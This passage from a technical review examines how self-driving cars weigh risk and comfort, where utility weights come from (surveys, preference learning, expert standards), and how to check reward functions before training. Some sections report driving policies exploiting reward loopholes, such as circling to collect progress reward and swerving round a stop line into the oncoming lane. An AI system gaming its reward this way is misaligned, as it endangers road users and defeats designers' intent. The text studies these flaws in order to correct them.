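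RSS also classifies a situation as either safe or dangerous, with nothing in between. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios* uses RSS only as a secondary check when deciding whether a tested car could have avoided a crash. The paper's main reference model brakes gradually as danger rises, which is closer to how people drive. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that RSS can assign responsibility badly when a driver departs from the prescribed response and other road users benefit.

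RSS doesn't rank the manoeuvres it permits, so a car still needs a utility function to choose between them. RSS is therefore suited to being an outer check on a planner that trades comfort against speed. The check will be reliable where its assumptions about braking are realistic, which no proof can establish.

### Who bears the risk

Under any of these arrangements, a planner can count harm without recording who would suffer it. A patent granted to Dolgov and Urmson in 2014 describes a car in the middle lane of a motorway that moves away from a lorry on one side and towards a small car on the other. This may well reduce the total risk, but over the millions of miles a fleet drives, even a slight imbalance in risk would shift some crashes and injuries from lorry drivers to drivers of small cars, who never agreed to it.

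Similarly, a car might leave more room behind heavy vehicles because hitting them is more dangerous for its passengers. It would then hit light vehicles more often, which tend to be cheaper and may belong to poorer people. For any decision about risk, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes between the people exposed to the risk, those who benefit from it and those who make the decision. In the overtaking example, these are the cyclist, the passengers and the developer.

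According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), existing risk-minimising planners assess risk only from the car's point of view. The paper's planner can also assess it from any other road user's point of view, and the risks generally differ. A manoeuvre can look safe from the car's point of view, where its plan is known, but dangerous to another driver, who has to guess that plan.

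Minimising the total harm to everyone doesn't guarantee a fair result either. Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, added a term for overall harm to an existing ethical planner and compared the two in 2,000 simulated scenarios:

| Harm to | Original planner | With the added term | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car itself | 11.50 | 9.86 | −14 per cent |
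| All other road users | 10.84 | 8.30 | −23 per cent |
| Vulnerable road users | 3.11 | 3.45 | +11 per cent |
| Everyone | 22.35 | 18.16 | −19 per cent |

The "other road users" in the table include vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Harm to the rest of this group fell by 37 per cent, from 7.73 to 4.85. Harm rose for the vulnerable road users, who have the least protection, and fell for everybody else. Wei and Wang call the increase slight and suggest that the weight on overall harm may have caused it. They also changed how the planner predicts other vehicles' movements, so the comparison can't show how much of either effect came from the new term.

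One way to prevent such trades is to stop a benefit to one person from cancelling a harm to another. *CARGO* (2026), a method for training groups of cooperating cars, does this when calculating a car's responsibility for danger to others. It compares the car's action with a safer reference and counts only increases in risk. Suppose an action raises the risk to a cyclist by 3 and lowers it by 2 for each of two drivers. Adding these changes gives −1, an overall improvement, whereas *CARGO* counts only the cyclist's increase and gives 3.

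This protects the cyclist, but it would also penalise a car for moving slightly closer to a cyclist to avoid a head-on crash with a full minibus. One compromise is to give extra weight to harm to vulnerable people. This lets the car avoid the minibus and makes the trade in Wei and Wang's results less likely, but somebody has to decide how much more an injury to a cyclist should count than the same injury to a passenger.

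## Where the weights come from

The weight on an injury to a cyclist, like every other weight in a utility function, has to come from somewhere. Developers can set it themselves, survey people's choices, infer it from how individuals drive or which drives they like, or take it from experts and the law. These sources support different claims:

| Source | What it can justify |
|---|---|
| Engineers' tuning | The car drives acceptably in the situations that the engineers tried |
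| Surveys of choices | The weights match what the people surveyed chose between the outcomes described |
| Comparisons or demonstrations | The car drives as particular people like, or as they drive themselves |
| Expert or legal standards | The car meets a norm that its developer can defend to outsiders |

A weight can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, a car whose weights suit its passenger perfectly may still pass cyclists closer than the law allows.

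### Engineers' tuning

Most of the weights quoted so far came from engineers, who usually adjust them by trial and error until the car behaves as they want. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call this work labour-intensive and brittle. Their example is GIGAFLOW, which learned to drive in simulation without human data and needed nine individually tuned reward terms to drive naturally and cautiously.

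Engineers have one advantage over survey respondents because they see how a weight affects the car's driving before they settle on it. But they stop adjusting the weight when the driving looks right to them. If they like brisk lane changes, the car will make them, even though nobody outside the team has agreed to that.

### A survey of choices

In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people on a Dutch university campus, 78 per cent of them students, to choose between actions for a self-driving car. They discarded two participants' answers after attention checks. Each participant answered 24 written scenarios from a pool of 30. Each scenario offered two actions and a status quo option, in which the car took no action. The actions differed in six attributes, including the age of the person harmed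 and how responsible that person was for the danger.

To turn the choices into weights, Gros and colleagues fitted a *multinomial logit model*. It gives each action a utility, which is the sum of the weights for its attribute levels, and assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the option with the highest utility. For actions A and B and the status quo N, the probability of choosing A is

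P(A) = e^U(A) / (e^U(A) + e^U(B) + e^U(N))

Among people who choose either action A or action B, half choose each if the two utilities are equal. If A's utility is higher by 1, 73 per cent choose A, and if it is higher by 2, 88 per cent do. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

The researchers fitted one set of weights to 12 "critical" scenarios, which all involved severe injury or death, and another to 18 "non-critical" ones with a minor injury at worst. The table lists the weights in the same order as the levels:

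| Attribute | Levels | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | none; minor injury; severe injury; death | –; –; 0.45; −0.70 | 1.09; −0.03; –; – |
| Psychological harm | none; low; moderate; severe trauma | –; –; −0.99; −1.54 | 0.02; −0.19; −0.53; −1.99 |
| Responsibility of the person harmed | full; partial; none; pushed into danger | 0; −1.40; −1.89; −1.47 | −0.23; −0.34; −0.72; −0.91 |
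| Age of the person harmed | 80 or over; 50–70; 20–49; child | 0; −0.33; −1.77; −1.30 | −0.48; −0.29; −0.63; −0.80 |
| Legality of the car's action | legal; minor; moderate; severe violation | 0; −1.71; −1.24; −1.87 | 0.02; −0.58; −0.65; −0.99 |
| Environmental harm | minimal; low; moderate; high | 0; 0.49; −0.41; −0.60 | −0.34; −0.32; −0.54; −1.00 |

Only the differences within an attribute matter, so the positive weight for severe injury doesn't mean that participants liked it.

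The two sets of weights are part of what Gros and colleagues call an *Ethical Goal Function*. If one action leads to severe injury or death and the other does not, the function selects the less harmful action. Otherwise it selects the action with the higher utility, using whichever set of weights applies. The first rule comes from a pilot study in which physical harm dominated every other attribute. The main experiment could not test this rule because no scenario paired a severe outcome with a mild one.

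### What the fitted weights imply

Some of the weights are hard to believe. In critical scenarios, moving from severe injury to death lowers utility by 1.15, but moving from legal driving to a minor infraction lowers it by 1.71. The survey's example of a minor infraction is briefly crossing into a bus lane to avoid an obstacle. Other things being equal, the function therefore ranks a lawful manoeuvre that kills somebody above one that severely injures them and crosses briefly into a bus lane. The logit formula predicts that 64 per cent of people would choose the lawful manoeuvre.

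The participants' own accounts suggest the opposite. All of them said a car should always take physical harm into account, but only 13 per cent said the same of legality, and 21 per cent thought legality should never count. The survey's design is a likelier explanation than a hidden concern for legality. The critical model has 23 parameters, but its data come from only 12 comparisons between two actions, plus the rare cases in which somebody chose the status quo. Many different sets of weights can fit so few comparisons about equally well. Gros and colleagues found 13 pairs of parameters in this model with correlations above 0.8, which means the data could hardly separate their effects.

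They therefore simplified both models to about 14 parameters each before testing how well the models predicted choices. The simplified models correctly predicted 63.8 per cent of the answers held back from fitting, ranging from 57.5 to 66.6 per cent across five rounds. This result provides little evidence about the full table of weights.

The models scored 63.8 per cent, about 14 percentage points better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Each scenario had three options, but chance is 50 per cent rather than 33 because Gros and colleagues left out the 3.4 per cent of answers that chose the status quo and had the models predict only A or B.

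Because participants disagreed with each other, no model that makes the same prediction for everybody could have been right 100 per cent of the time. Their agreement was 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the two actions were about equally popular overall, such a model could be right at most about 77 per cent of the time. The simplified models achieved roughly half of the possible gain over chance. Their test was probably also easy. Each round held back 417 or 418 answers, which is not a multiple of the 24 that each person gave, so the split was by answer and not by person. With around 70 answers per scenario, every test scenario had almost certainly also appeared in the data used to fit the models.

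### From dilemmas to driving

Gros and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and expect other countries to derive their own weights. Even for the Netherlands, the sample was narrow. Four in five participants were between 18 and 24, and only 8 per cent travelled mainly by car. The format may also matter, since earlier research found that people give more utilitarian answers when they see a dilemma in an immersive form than when they read it.

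A more representative sample would still leave a gap between the survey and ordinary driving, because the six attributes do not include passenger comfort or time delay. Delay was on a longer list of candidates but didn't make the final six. The function therefore gives no basis for deciding how much risk a car behind a cyclist should take to save 20 seconds, or whether braking hard is worse than arriving late.

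The scenarios also described outcomes as certain. A planner deals in small probabilities, and, as the gamble method showed, its utilities should reflect which risks people would accept. Logit weights instead reflect how consistently people choose. If every participant chose more consistently but kept the same preferences, all the weights would grow in magnitude. Comparing weights between the two models is therefore risky, yet Gros and colleagues do so when they conclude that responsibility matters more in critical scenarios. The weight for harming a blameless person is −1.89 in critical scenarios and −0.72 in non-critical ones, but part of that gap could come from a difference in consistency.

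### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons

A developer can also infer weights from what one person does or likes. Bıyık (2022) tries to do this in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis on robot learning. Most of its experiments assume that a person values a trajectory by a weighted sum of the trajectory's attributes.

One kind of evidence is a demonstration, in which a person drives and the method looks for weights that would have made that drive a likely choice, much as Aurora does with its expert drivers. Demonstrations are informative because they include an action at every step. But people may not want a car that copies them. Bıyık cites research suggesting that people prefer a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do.

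Comparisons avoid this problem. The person watches two trajectories and picks the better one, and the method treats the answer as a logit choice:

P(τ₁ over τ₂) = e^βR(τ₁) / (e^βR(τ₁) + e^βR(τ₂))

*R* is the weighted sum, and β describes how reliably the person picks the better trajectory. The method assigns a probability to every possible set of weights rather than keeping a single best estimate. It updates these probabilities after each answer, as a planner updates its belief about hidden traffic.

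Suppose a passenger is equally likely to be cautious or hurried. Waiting behind a van scores 1 point more than passing it under the cautious weights and 1 point less under the hurried ones. With β at 1, a cautious passenger would choose to wait 73 per cent of the time and a hurried one 27 per cent. If the passenger chooses to wait, the probability that they are cautious rises from 50 to 73 per cent. After three such answers, it is 95 per cent.

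A single comparison carries little information, so Bıyık recommends starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons. In a simulated driving task, one initial demonstration significantly sped up learning. An earlier technique for choosing comparisons often produced pairs of trajectories that people could barely tell apart, and answers to such questions are close to random whatever the person's weights are. Bıyık instead chooses questions whose answers the software can't predict but the person can give easily. Participants found these questions easier and preferred the behaviour that the robots learned from them.

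In one driving study, most participants' learned weights fitted ordinary driving, but one person preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. Another regarded some collisions as near misses and thought them acceptable for the sake of keeping up speed. The learned weights were also less certain for these two people. A method that accurately learns people's preferences will also learn preferences like these, unless the developer fixes the weight on collisions separately.

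### Preferences that shift with the traffic

A passenger may be patient in flowing traffic and impatient after another car cuts in. Software built on one fixed set of weights will treat this change as random error. Bıyık and co-workers therefore modelled a person as having two sets of weights, with a probability of switching between them that depends on what has just happened on the road.

An ordinary comparison can't reveal such a switch, so each question has three parts. The participant first watches an opening scene, then chooses between two ways it could continue, and finally chooses between two continuations of the preferred one. The second choice shows whether the earlier events have changed what the participant wants.

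In tests with simulated people whose preferences shifted, the method recovered both sets of weights and the pattern of switching, even when the answers contained errors. It learned faster when it selected its own questions.

The results with real participants were different. Participants varied widely in how much they cared about staying in the centre of the lane and away from the edge of the road, but had very similar weights for speed and avoiding collisions. The two sets of weights learned for each participant did not differ significantly. Most participants rated trajectories that were optimal under their learned weights highly, and above those from altered or random weights. The study therefore supports learning a person's preferences from comparisons, but it does not show that real people's preferences shift with the behaviour of other drivers, perhaps because a simulated scene is too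 mild to make anyone impatient.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Human data can also shape a car's behaviour without producing explicit weights. Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies by *self-play*, in which copies of the same policy control all the traffic in a simulator and learn from each other. The written reward was 1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. It did not penalise driving on the wrong side of the road or squeezing through a narrow gap.

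They then trained a second model to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving, equivalent to 200 clips of nine seconds. Self-play started afresh, with a penalty for departing from this imitator:

loss = L + λ × D

*L* is the usual training loss for the written reward, *D* measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the imitator's in the situations the policy meets, and λ sets how much that difference counts. The policy was trained for the equivalent of about 63 years.

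The table shows how often things went wrong in simulated drives among replayed human traffic. The last column is for SMART, a method based mainly on imitation, which used the same amount of human data.

| | Self-play alone | Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | SMART with 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 2.7 per cent | 2.0 per cent | 17.9 per cent |
| At-fault collision | 2.1 per cent | 0.7 per cent | 12.5 per cent |
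| Leaving the road | 0.6 per cent | 1.4 per cent | 16.8 per cent |

Self-play alone did better when every vehicle ran the same policy, with a collision rate of 1.0 per cent. The written reward allows many driving styles that work among identical cars, and the recordings steered training towards one that causes fewer collisions in human traffic.

Much of the difference was in pace, with the average drive taking 3.8 seconds without human data and 6.4 seconds with it. Discounting favoured faster driving, as in the earlier simulation of a two-lane highway. Policies with human data also kept larger gaps, yielded at junctions and avoided cutting in, although the reward had no terms for these behaviours. Their at-fault collisions were also less severe. The share with a change in speed above 15 mph fell from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent.

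The gain in safety is less clear than it looks from the at-fault figure, because the policy with human data left the road more than twice as often. As a result, almost the same share of drives reached the destination without a collision or leaving the road, 96.8 per cent with the data and 96.7 per cent without it. Replayed traffic also can't react to the car, so the results may not carry over to real streets. Somebody still has to choose λ, which sets how far human habits can override the written reward.

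Cornelisse and colleagues used Waymo's public dataset, but only the path of the vehicle that collected the data, because its recordings were usually the best. The resulting driving style therefore reflects how Waymo's data-collection cars moved, not how drivers in general behave or what the public said it wanted.

### Expert and legal standards

Legal standards rely on an idealised driver. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which develops international vehicle rules, publishes models of a "competent and careful" driver for emergencies such as another car cutting in or the car in front braking. Regulators can compare a self-driving car with these models on measures such as headway and time to collision. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, point out that these cases are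 ethically simple, because everybody benefits when the car avoids the crash. The models do not cover how long a car should wait behind a cyclist.

Suryana and colleagues asked 18 experts, 12 from universities and six from industry, to consider a car that comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The car's passenger is on the way to an important meeting. A double yellow line forbids crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty.

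Only one expert, a specialist in the law on self-driving vehicles, said that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several others thought it should overtake, for reasons that went well beyond the passenger's meeting:

- a car that follows closely for a long time can make the cyclist anxious;
- drivers stuck behind may become frustrated and take risks;
- disrupted traffic causes more emissions;
- passengers who find the car too timid may take over the controls.

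One expert considered it safer to avoid the manoeuvre, while another thought holding up traffic created more danger. The law was also less clear than the scenario suggested, as one expert believed British rules allow drivers to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph.

From these answers, Suryana and colleagues derive an order of priority. Safety comes first, and efficiency, comfort and smooth interaction with others come next. The car should obey traffic rules by default, unless doing so defeats those aims without making anybody safer. It may therefore cross the line if the road is clear, but not to save time if that would put the cyclist at risk.

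The evidence for this order is weaker than it looks, because the interview questions asked what would happen next, and only some experts went on to say what should happen. The order also doesn't specify how long the car should wait before crossing the line or how clear the opposite lane must be, so an engineer would still have to choose those values.

It also conflicts with the Dutch survey, which lists driving on the wrong side of the road to avoid an obstacle as a severe violation. In the non-critical model, the penalty for such a violation is 1.01, nearly as large as the 1.12 for causing a minor injury. A planner with the students' weights would cross the line much less readily than most of the experts who gave an opinion. Part of the disagreement may come from the wording, since survey participants were given a category of violation, while the experts were shown an empty road in their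 interviews.

### Whose preferences count?

Later in the same interviews, Suryana and colleagues described three people with a stake in the decision. The passenger wants to arrive on time, the cyclist wants the car to keep a safe distance, and a road policymaker wants everybody to stay in their lane. Each possible action satisfies two of them:

| Action | Passenger | Cyclist | Policymaker |
|---|---|---|---|
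| Stay behind | no | yes | yes |
| Overtake within the lane | yes | no | yes |
| Overtake in the opposite lane | yes | yes | no |

Counting how many people each action satisfies produces a three-way tie, so choosing an action means deciding whose interest to put second. The experts ranked the three people by importance, but Suryana and colleagues left those rankings for later work.

The source of the weights often settles this question without anyone asking it. If a car learns from its passenger's comparisons, the cyclist's fright counts only as much as the passenger cares about it. A survey of the public includes cyclists, but it may also include people who will never share a road with the car. In the Dutch sample, more than half the participants mainly walked or cycled, so they might well judge a close pass differently from commuters who drive.

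Averaging everybody's weights is not neutral either. Bıyık and co-workers simulated pairs of people with different aims in a spacecraft-landing game and a robot-arm task. A model with two sets of weights improved as it received more answers, but a model with one set did not. They also prove that, with enough data, rankings of six trajectories can tell two such groups apart. Their proof does not guarantee this for pairwise comparisons. A developer who collects only pairwise choices could therefore end up with a compromise that suits neither group and not notice.

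One defensible approach is to let passengers set the trade-offs that affect only themselves, such as accepting a rougher ride to arrive sooner. They have no similar claim to decide how much danger a cyclist should face, so that weight, or a limit on the risk, should come from a public standard that covers cyclists' interests. In the interviews, one expert made the related point that cars should treat all road users equally, whether or not they own a vehicle, and another said that safety features should not be reserved for people who can afford expensive models.

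The division is hard to apply because few driving choices affect only the passenger. Braking late affects the passenger's comfort, but it also gives the driver behind less time to react.

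## Checking whether a utility function prefers good driving

Weights from any of these sources can still produce a utility function that ranks drives badly. Developers often notice only after training, when a car does something odd and it is hard to tell whether the function or the training caused it. But they can also test the function before training by calculating how it scores a few drives that everyone would rank in the same order.

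Knox and colleagues propose eight checks. A utility function that fails any of the first five in the table has a flaw, and failing any of the last three is a reason to look at it more closely.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The function rewards a way of driving instead of an outcome |
| Preference order | It scores a drive above one that people agree is better |
| Indifference point | It accepts more risk than people would |
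| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that a policy has learned earns extra reward |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no effect on the score |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the function until one policy drove well |
| Incomplete description | A publication leaves out part of the function or the task |

### Preference order

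People find it hard to score drives consistently, but they can often easily say which of two is better. Knox and colleagues compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway through its trip. They presume that every stakeholder would prefer the parked car, so a utility function should give it the higher score.

The reward function published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 fails this check. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It deducts 2 points for leaving the lane completely and at most 0.00002 for collision damage. On a 1 km route, a car that leaves its lane and crashes halfway at 60 km/h scores 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 points, while a parked car scores 0. The crash would need a further penalty of more than 501 points to rank below staying parked.

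The same check can expose a problem with a single attribute. Suppose progress is the share of the route that the car completes. Then a taxi service that always drops passengers off halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service, since being stranded halfway can be worse than never leaving.

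Benchmark scores can have this problem too. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a driving policy on BehaviorBench, which gives a simulated task a score of zero if the car misses its goal or causes a collision. A car that never moves scores the same as one that causes a crash. On a set of difficult tasks, the policy ran out of time in 23.1 per cent of runs and caused a collision in 3.8 per cent. Switching it to a more aggressive style raised its score from 58.5 to 69.9, but at-fault collisions also rose, to 4.4 per cent. Readers can see that increase only because the paper reports collisions separately from the score.

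*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the check from single pairs to a metric of how well a reward function's preferences match a person's. The metric can mislead designers if the person's answers don't reflect what they believe.

### Indifference points

A function that ranks a certain crash below staying parked may still tolerate a very high risk of one. By the continuity axiom, there is some probability of success, *p*, at which the function rates a risky drive and not driving as equally good. This is the *indifference point*:

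U(parked) = p × U(success) + (1 − p) × U(crash)

In an example from Knox and colleagues, a successful drive scores 10, staying parked scores −5 and crashing halfway scores −10. Then

−5 = 10p − 10(1 − p)

and *p* is 0.25, or one success for every three crashes. On a 1 km route, each crash comes after half a kilometre of driving, and a third of a successful drive adds another 0.33 km. The function is therefore indifferent at 0.83 km per collision, and it ranks any policy that drives further than that between collisions above staying parked. In general,

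km per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

For example, a 2018 reward function for crossing a junction with a blocked view gives 1 point for reaching the far side and deducts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimate that a successful crossing takes four seconds and scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit scores −1. The indifference point, where trying to cross scores the same on average as waiting, is a success rate of 0.83, or about five successful crossings per crash. Because the route is only 20 metres long, this comes to 0.11 km per collision. A longer route would give a larger distance, but one crash for every five successes is unacceptable on any route.

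### What the survey found

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 that used reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten in detail and could compute the scores for nine. Seven of the nine functions ranked crashing halfway above staying parked. The other two ranked these outcomes correctly, but one allowed a collision every 0.11 km and the other about every 1 km.

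For comparison, the researchers estimated how far people drive between police-reported collisions. Even under the strictest of the nine functions, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as drunk Americans aged 16 or 17 would be acceptable. The comparison gives only a rough bound on what society tolerates, based on the law allowing sober teenagers to drive but not drunk ones.

These results show what driving the functions would allow, not how often the trained cars crashed. One function was for a racing game, where crashes hurt nobody. The calculations also leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Still, most of the functions fail by so much that better estimates of speed or route length would hardly change the result.

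More recent reward functions can look lenient too. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If a parked car scores 0, a car scores the same on these terms alone by arriving twice for every five collisions with vehicles, or three times for every five with pedestrians or cyclists. Safe reinforcement learning often limits danger through a separate cost function, so these ratios may not fully reflect how strongly the method discourages collisions.

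The length of the drive also affects the result. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. A collision makes the score for the whole stretch −5, whatever progress the car made. Within one stretch, a crash therefore ranks below standing still. Over a longer drive, it would rank above standing still if the earlier stretches had earned more than 5 points in total.

### Do harsh penalties stop a car from driving?

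A policy crashes often early in training, so a harsh collision penalty can teach it not to move. This gives researchers a practical reason to keep the penalty low. Suppose arriving is worth 1 point and staying parked 0. If the policy crashes in 10 per cent of its drives, driving scores higher on average than parking only when the collision penalty is below 9. A policy that crashes once in a million drives would still drive with a penalty of 999,000.

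*DriveMind* (2025) offers some support for this concern. In its comparison of driving rewards, policies trained only with a collision penalty barely moved. But that reward gave nothing for progress, so the result shows that the utility function must reward progress, not that collision penalties have to be small. Another reward, dominated by large safety penalties, produced comfortable but often overly cautious driving.

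Knox and colleagues reply that the best penalty for learning depends on how well the policy drives, whereas the true reward function describes the task and should stay the same. Developers could start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a low collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues leave a practical demonstration to future work.

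### Hints, omissions and trial and error

*Reward shaping* means adding rewards that guide a policy towards good behaviour when rewards for the real outcomes are too rare to learn from. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 papers, and arguably in two more. Some functions rewarded overtaking, and others penalised changing lanes or turning the steering wheel. Each of these rewards and penalties sometimes encourages bad driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

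A fuel cost could also discourage a car from accelerating out of danger. But fuel is a real cost, so designers want the car to trade it against safety, as long as the weights are right. They don't want the car to give up safety to collect points for a hint.

Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policies unchanged. One gives each state a value and rewards the car for the change in that value. Without discounting, a car that drives in a circle gains no shaping reward overall, because it ends where it began. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, eight used shaping, and none of these separated the shaping rewards from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee.

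Missing attributes are harder to spot, because nothing in the formula points to them. Knox and colleagues judged that all ten functions left out at least one of these:

- progress, travel time and collisions;
- obeying the law;
- fuel consumption and wear on the vehicle;
- passengers' experience;
- effects on people and places outside the car.

An omission from the reward may also change which inputs a policy learns to give weight to. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compared driving networks with the same design and training data but different rewards. The share of attention on the planned route, meaning the weight the network gives to that input, differed by a factor of two between the minimal and the complete reward.

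The terms of a utility function can also overlap. If a function penalises both collisions and repair bills, it counts collision damage to the car twice. But removing the collision penalty would leave out injuries, and removing the repair penalty would leave out ordinary wear.

Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. A function tuned this way may suit only the training method, training time and scenes that its designers used. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence of such overfitting from an experiment that imitated this process. Experts also tended to judge each action separately, although training maximises the total reward over a whole drive.

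Testing in more demanding traffic doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a car with a flawed reward crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, which exposed the flaw. Choosing test scenes expected to reveal the most about the intended reward worked better than choosing scenes that looked difficult.

The last check matters because a published reward formula can be impossible to evaluate without the discount factor, step length and conditions for ending a drive. For example, if a penalty applies at every step, halving the step length doubles that penalty's total over a drive, while the collision penalty stays the same. Only one of the ten papers fully described the reward and all three of these details.

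Abouelazm and colleagues found no other comprehensive method for validating reward functions when they reviewed the field in 2024. They point out that the checks are manual and can be hard to apply, since nobody can list every behaviour a function might encourage. They suggest that software that generates dangerous traffic scenes could be a first step towards automating them.

### Finding loopholes

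*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the written reward function in a way its designers did not want. A classic example is a vehicle that drives in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. Knox and colleagues think the term misplaces the fault, because the learner has correctly maximised a flawed function. To test for a loophole, they suggest taking a drive with the unwanted behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and scoring both versions. If the original scores higher, the function is probably at fault.

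Developers can sometimes find a loophole in a score before a policy exploits it. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the human ratings in WOD-E2E. The dataset's standard score compares a planned path with rated trajectories only at three and five seconds, so a policy trained on it could plan an implausible swerve between those times without lowering its score. The policy could also match whichever highly rated trajectory was easiest, because only the best match counts. The paper's training version of the score checks the path every second from one to five seconds and combines the matches using weights that the policy cannot influence.

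### A self-play study in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe in unusual detail what a policy learns from its reward. They trained two networks by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with 436 km of lanes, largely following the method of the earlier system Gigaflow. They eventually want to run a policy on a real car in the city. Each training run placed 32 vehicles in an area 200 metres square for 20 to 40 seconds, along with parked vehicles and pedestrians on fixed paths.

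The reward had these terms, where *v* is the car's speed in m/s and each *C* is a separate coefficient:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | 0.25 |
| Hitting another vehicle | −C × (1 + 0.1v), with C from 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the road edge | −C × (1 + 0.1v), with C from 0 to 1 |
| Crossing the stop line of a red light | −C, with C from 0 to 1 |
| Each step with acceleration above 3 m/s² | −C, with C from 0 to 0.01 |
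| Each step, for position and direction in the lane | a small reward or penalty |
| Each step at 2.5 m/s or more along the lane | up to 0.00025 |

Each step lasted a tenth of a second. The coefficients varied randomly between vehicles, and the network received them as inputs, so one policy could drive in many styles. For testing, the researchers set every coefficient to its maximum.

Both networks did worse than Gigaflow on CARLA's routes, partly because of red-light violations. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of these by the better-studied network. About 84 per cent seemed to come from a difference in definitions. The training reward allowed the car to continue if it had crossed the stop line before the light turned red, but CARLA also counts a violation if the car is not yet fully inside the junction. In the other 16 per cent, the car avoided the training penalty by moving into the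 oncoming lane and driving round the end of the stop line, which covered only the lane entering the junction.

The reward had no term for giving way at stop lines, which the researchers treated as yield lines because yield signs are much more common in Tartu. To test whether the lines affected the cars' behaviour, they built 63 scenes in which a car on a side road and a car on the main road would collide if neither slowed down. No cars collided, but the car on the side road, which should give way, did so in only 41 per cent of the scenes. The car on the main road gave way in the rest. When the researchers hid the lines from the network, the outcome changed in one of the 63 scenes. The cars had learned to avoid each other but showed no sign of using the rule about who goes first.

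That may be enough when the same policy controls both cars, but people on a main road expect side traffic to wait. In CARLA, the researchers also watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62 per cent, the car had no one to give way to. In 24 per cent, it stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place. In the remaining 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

Behaviour towards pedestrians was also inconsistent. The car stopped for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing in 39 per cent of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking across, the car stopped in 14 per cent of cases, passed behind them in 71 per cent and passed in front of them in 15 per cent. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind as yielding, which gives a total of 85 per cent, although a pedestrian might not regard a close pass as yielding.

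Some sensible habits emerged without a specific reward. In all but one of 128 scenes where the car started in the wrong lane for a turn, it changed lanes before turning. Before left turns, however, it often waited until the last one to three seconds to change lanes.

The coefficients changed behaviour mostly as intended. Cars kept close to whatever position in the lane their coefficients favoured. Cars with a low penalty for hitting the road edge hit it more often, but once the coefficient reached 0.25, raising it further made no difference. Pairs in which both cars had a collision coefficient below 0.1 made up 1 per cent of all pairs but 8 per cent of collisions. A careful driver could apparently do little to make up for a reckless one, since one car had a coefficient below 0.1 in 49 per cent of collisions, although only about 19 per cent of random pairs would include such a car.

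### Scoring the Tartu reward

The checks also apply to this reward function. At 10 m/s, the largest possible collision penalty is 1 × (1 + 0.1 × 10) = 2, the value of eight waypoints. A car receives at most eight waypoints in one run, and reaching them takes about 40 seconds at an average of five seconds each. Ignoring the small per-step terms, a perfect run scores 2, a crash halfway scores 4 × 0.25 − 2 = −1, and staying parked scores 0.

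At its strictest setting, the reward therefore ranks a crash below staying parked, unlike seven of the nine functions in the earlier survey. But its indifference point is one third, meaning one perfect run for every two crashes. A perfect run at 10 m/s covers 400 metres, so this comes to 0.4 km per collision.

This calculation understates how strongly the reward discourages collisions once a car is moving. If the collision coefficient is 0.5 or more, a crash also ends the car's run, so the car loses all later reward. If the penalty of 2 were the only loss, a risky manoeuvre that would gain one extra waypoint would be worth taking when the chance of a collision is below one in nine. If a crash would also make the car lose eight later waypoints, the limit would fall to one in 17. With a coefficient of 0.1, a crash at 10 m/s subtracts 0.2, less than a single waypoint adds, and the car carries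 on.

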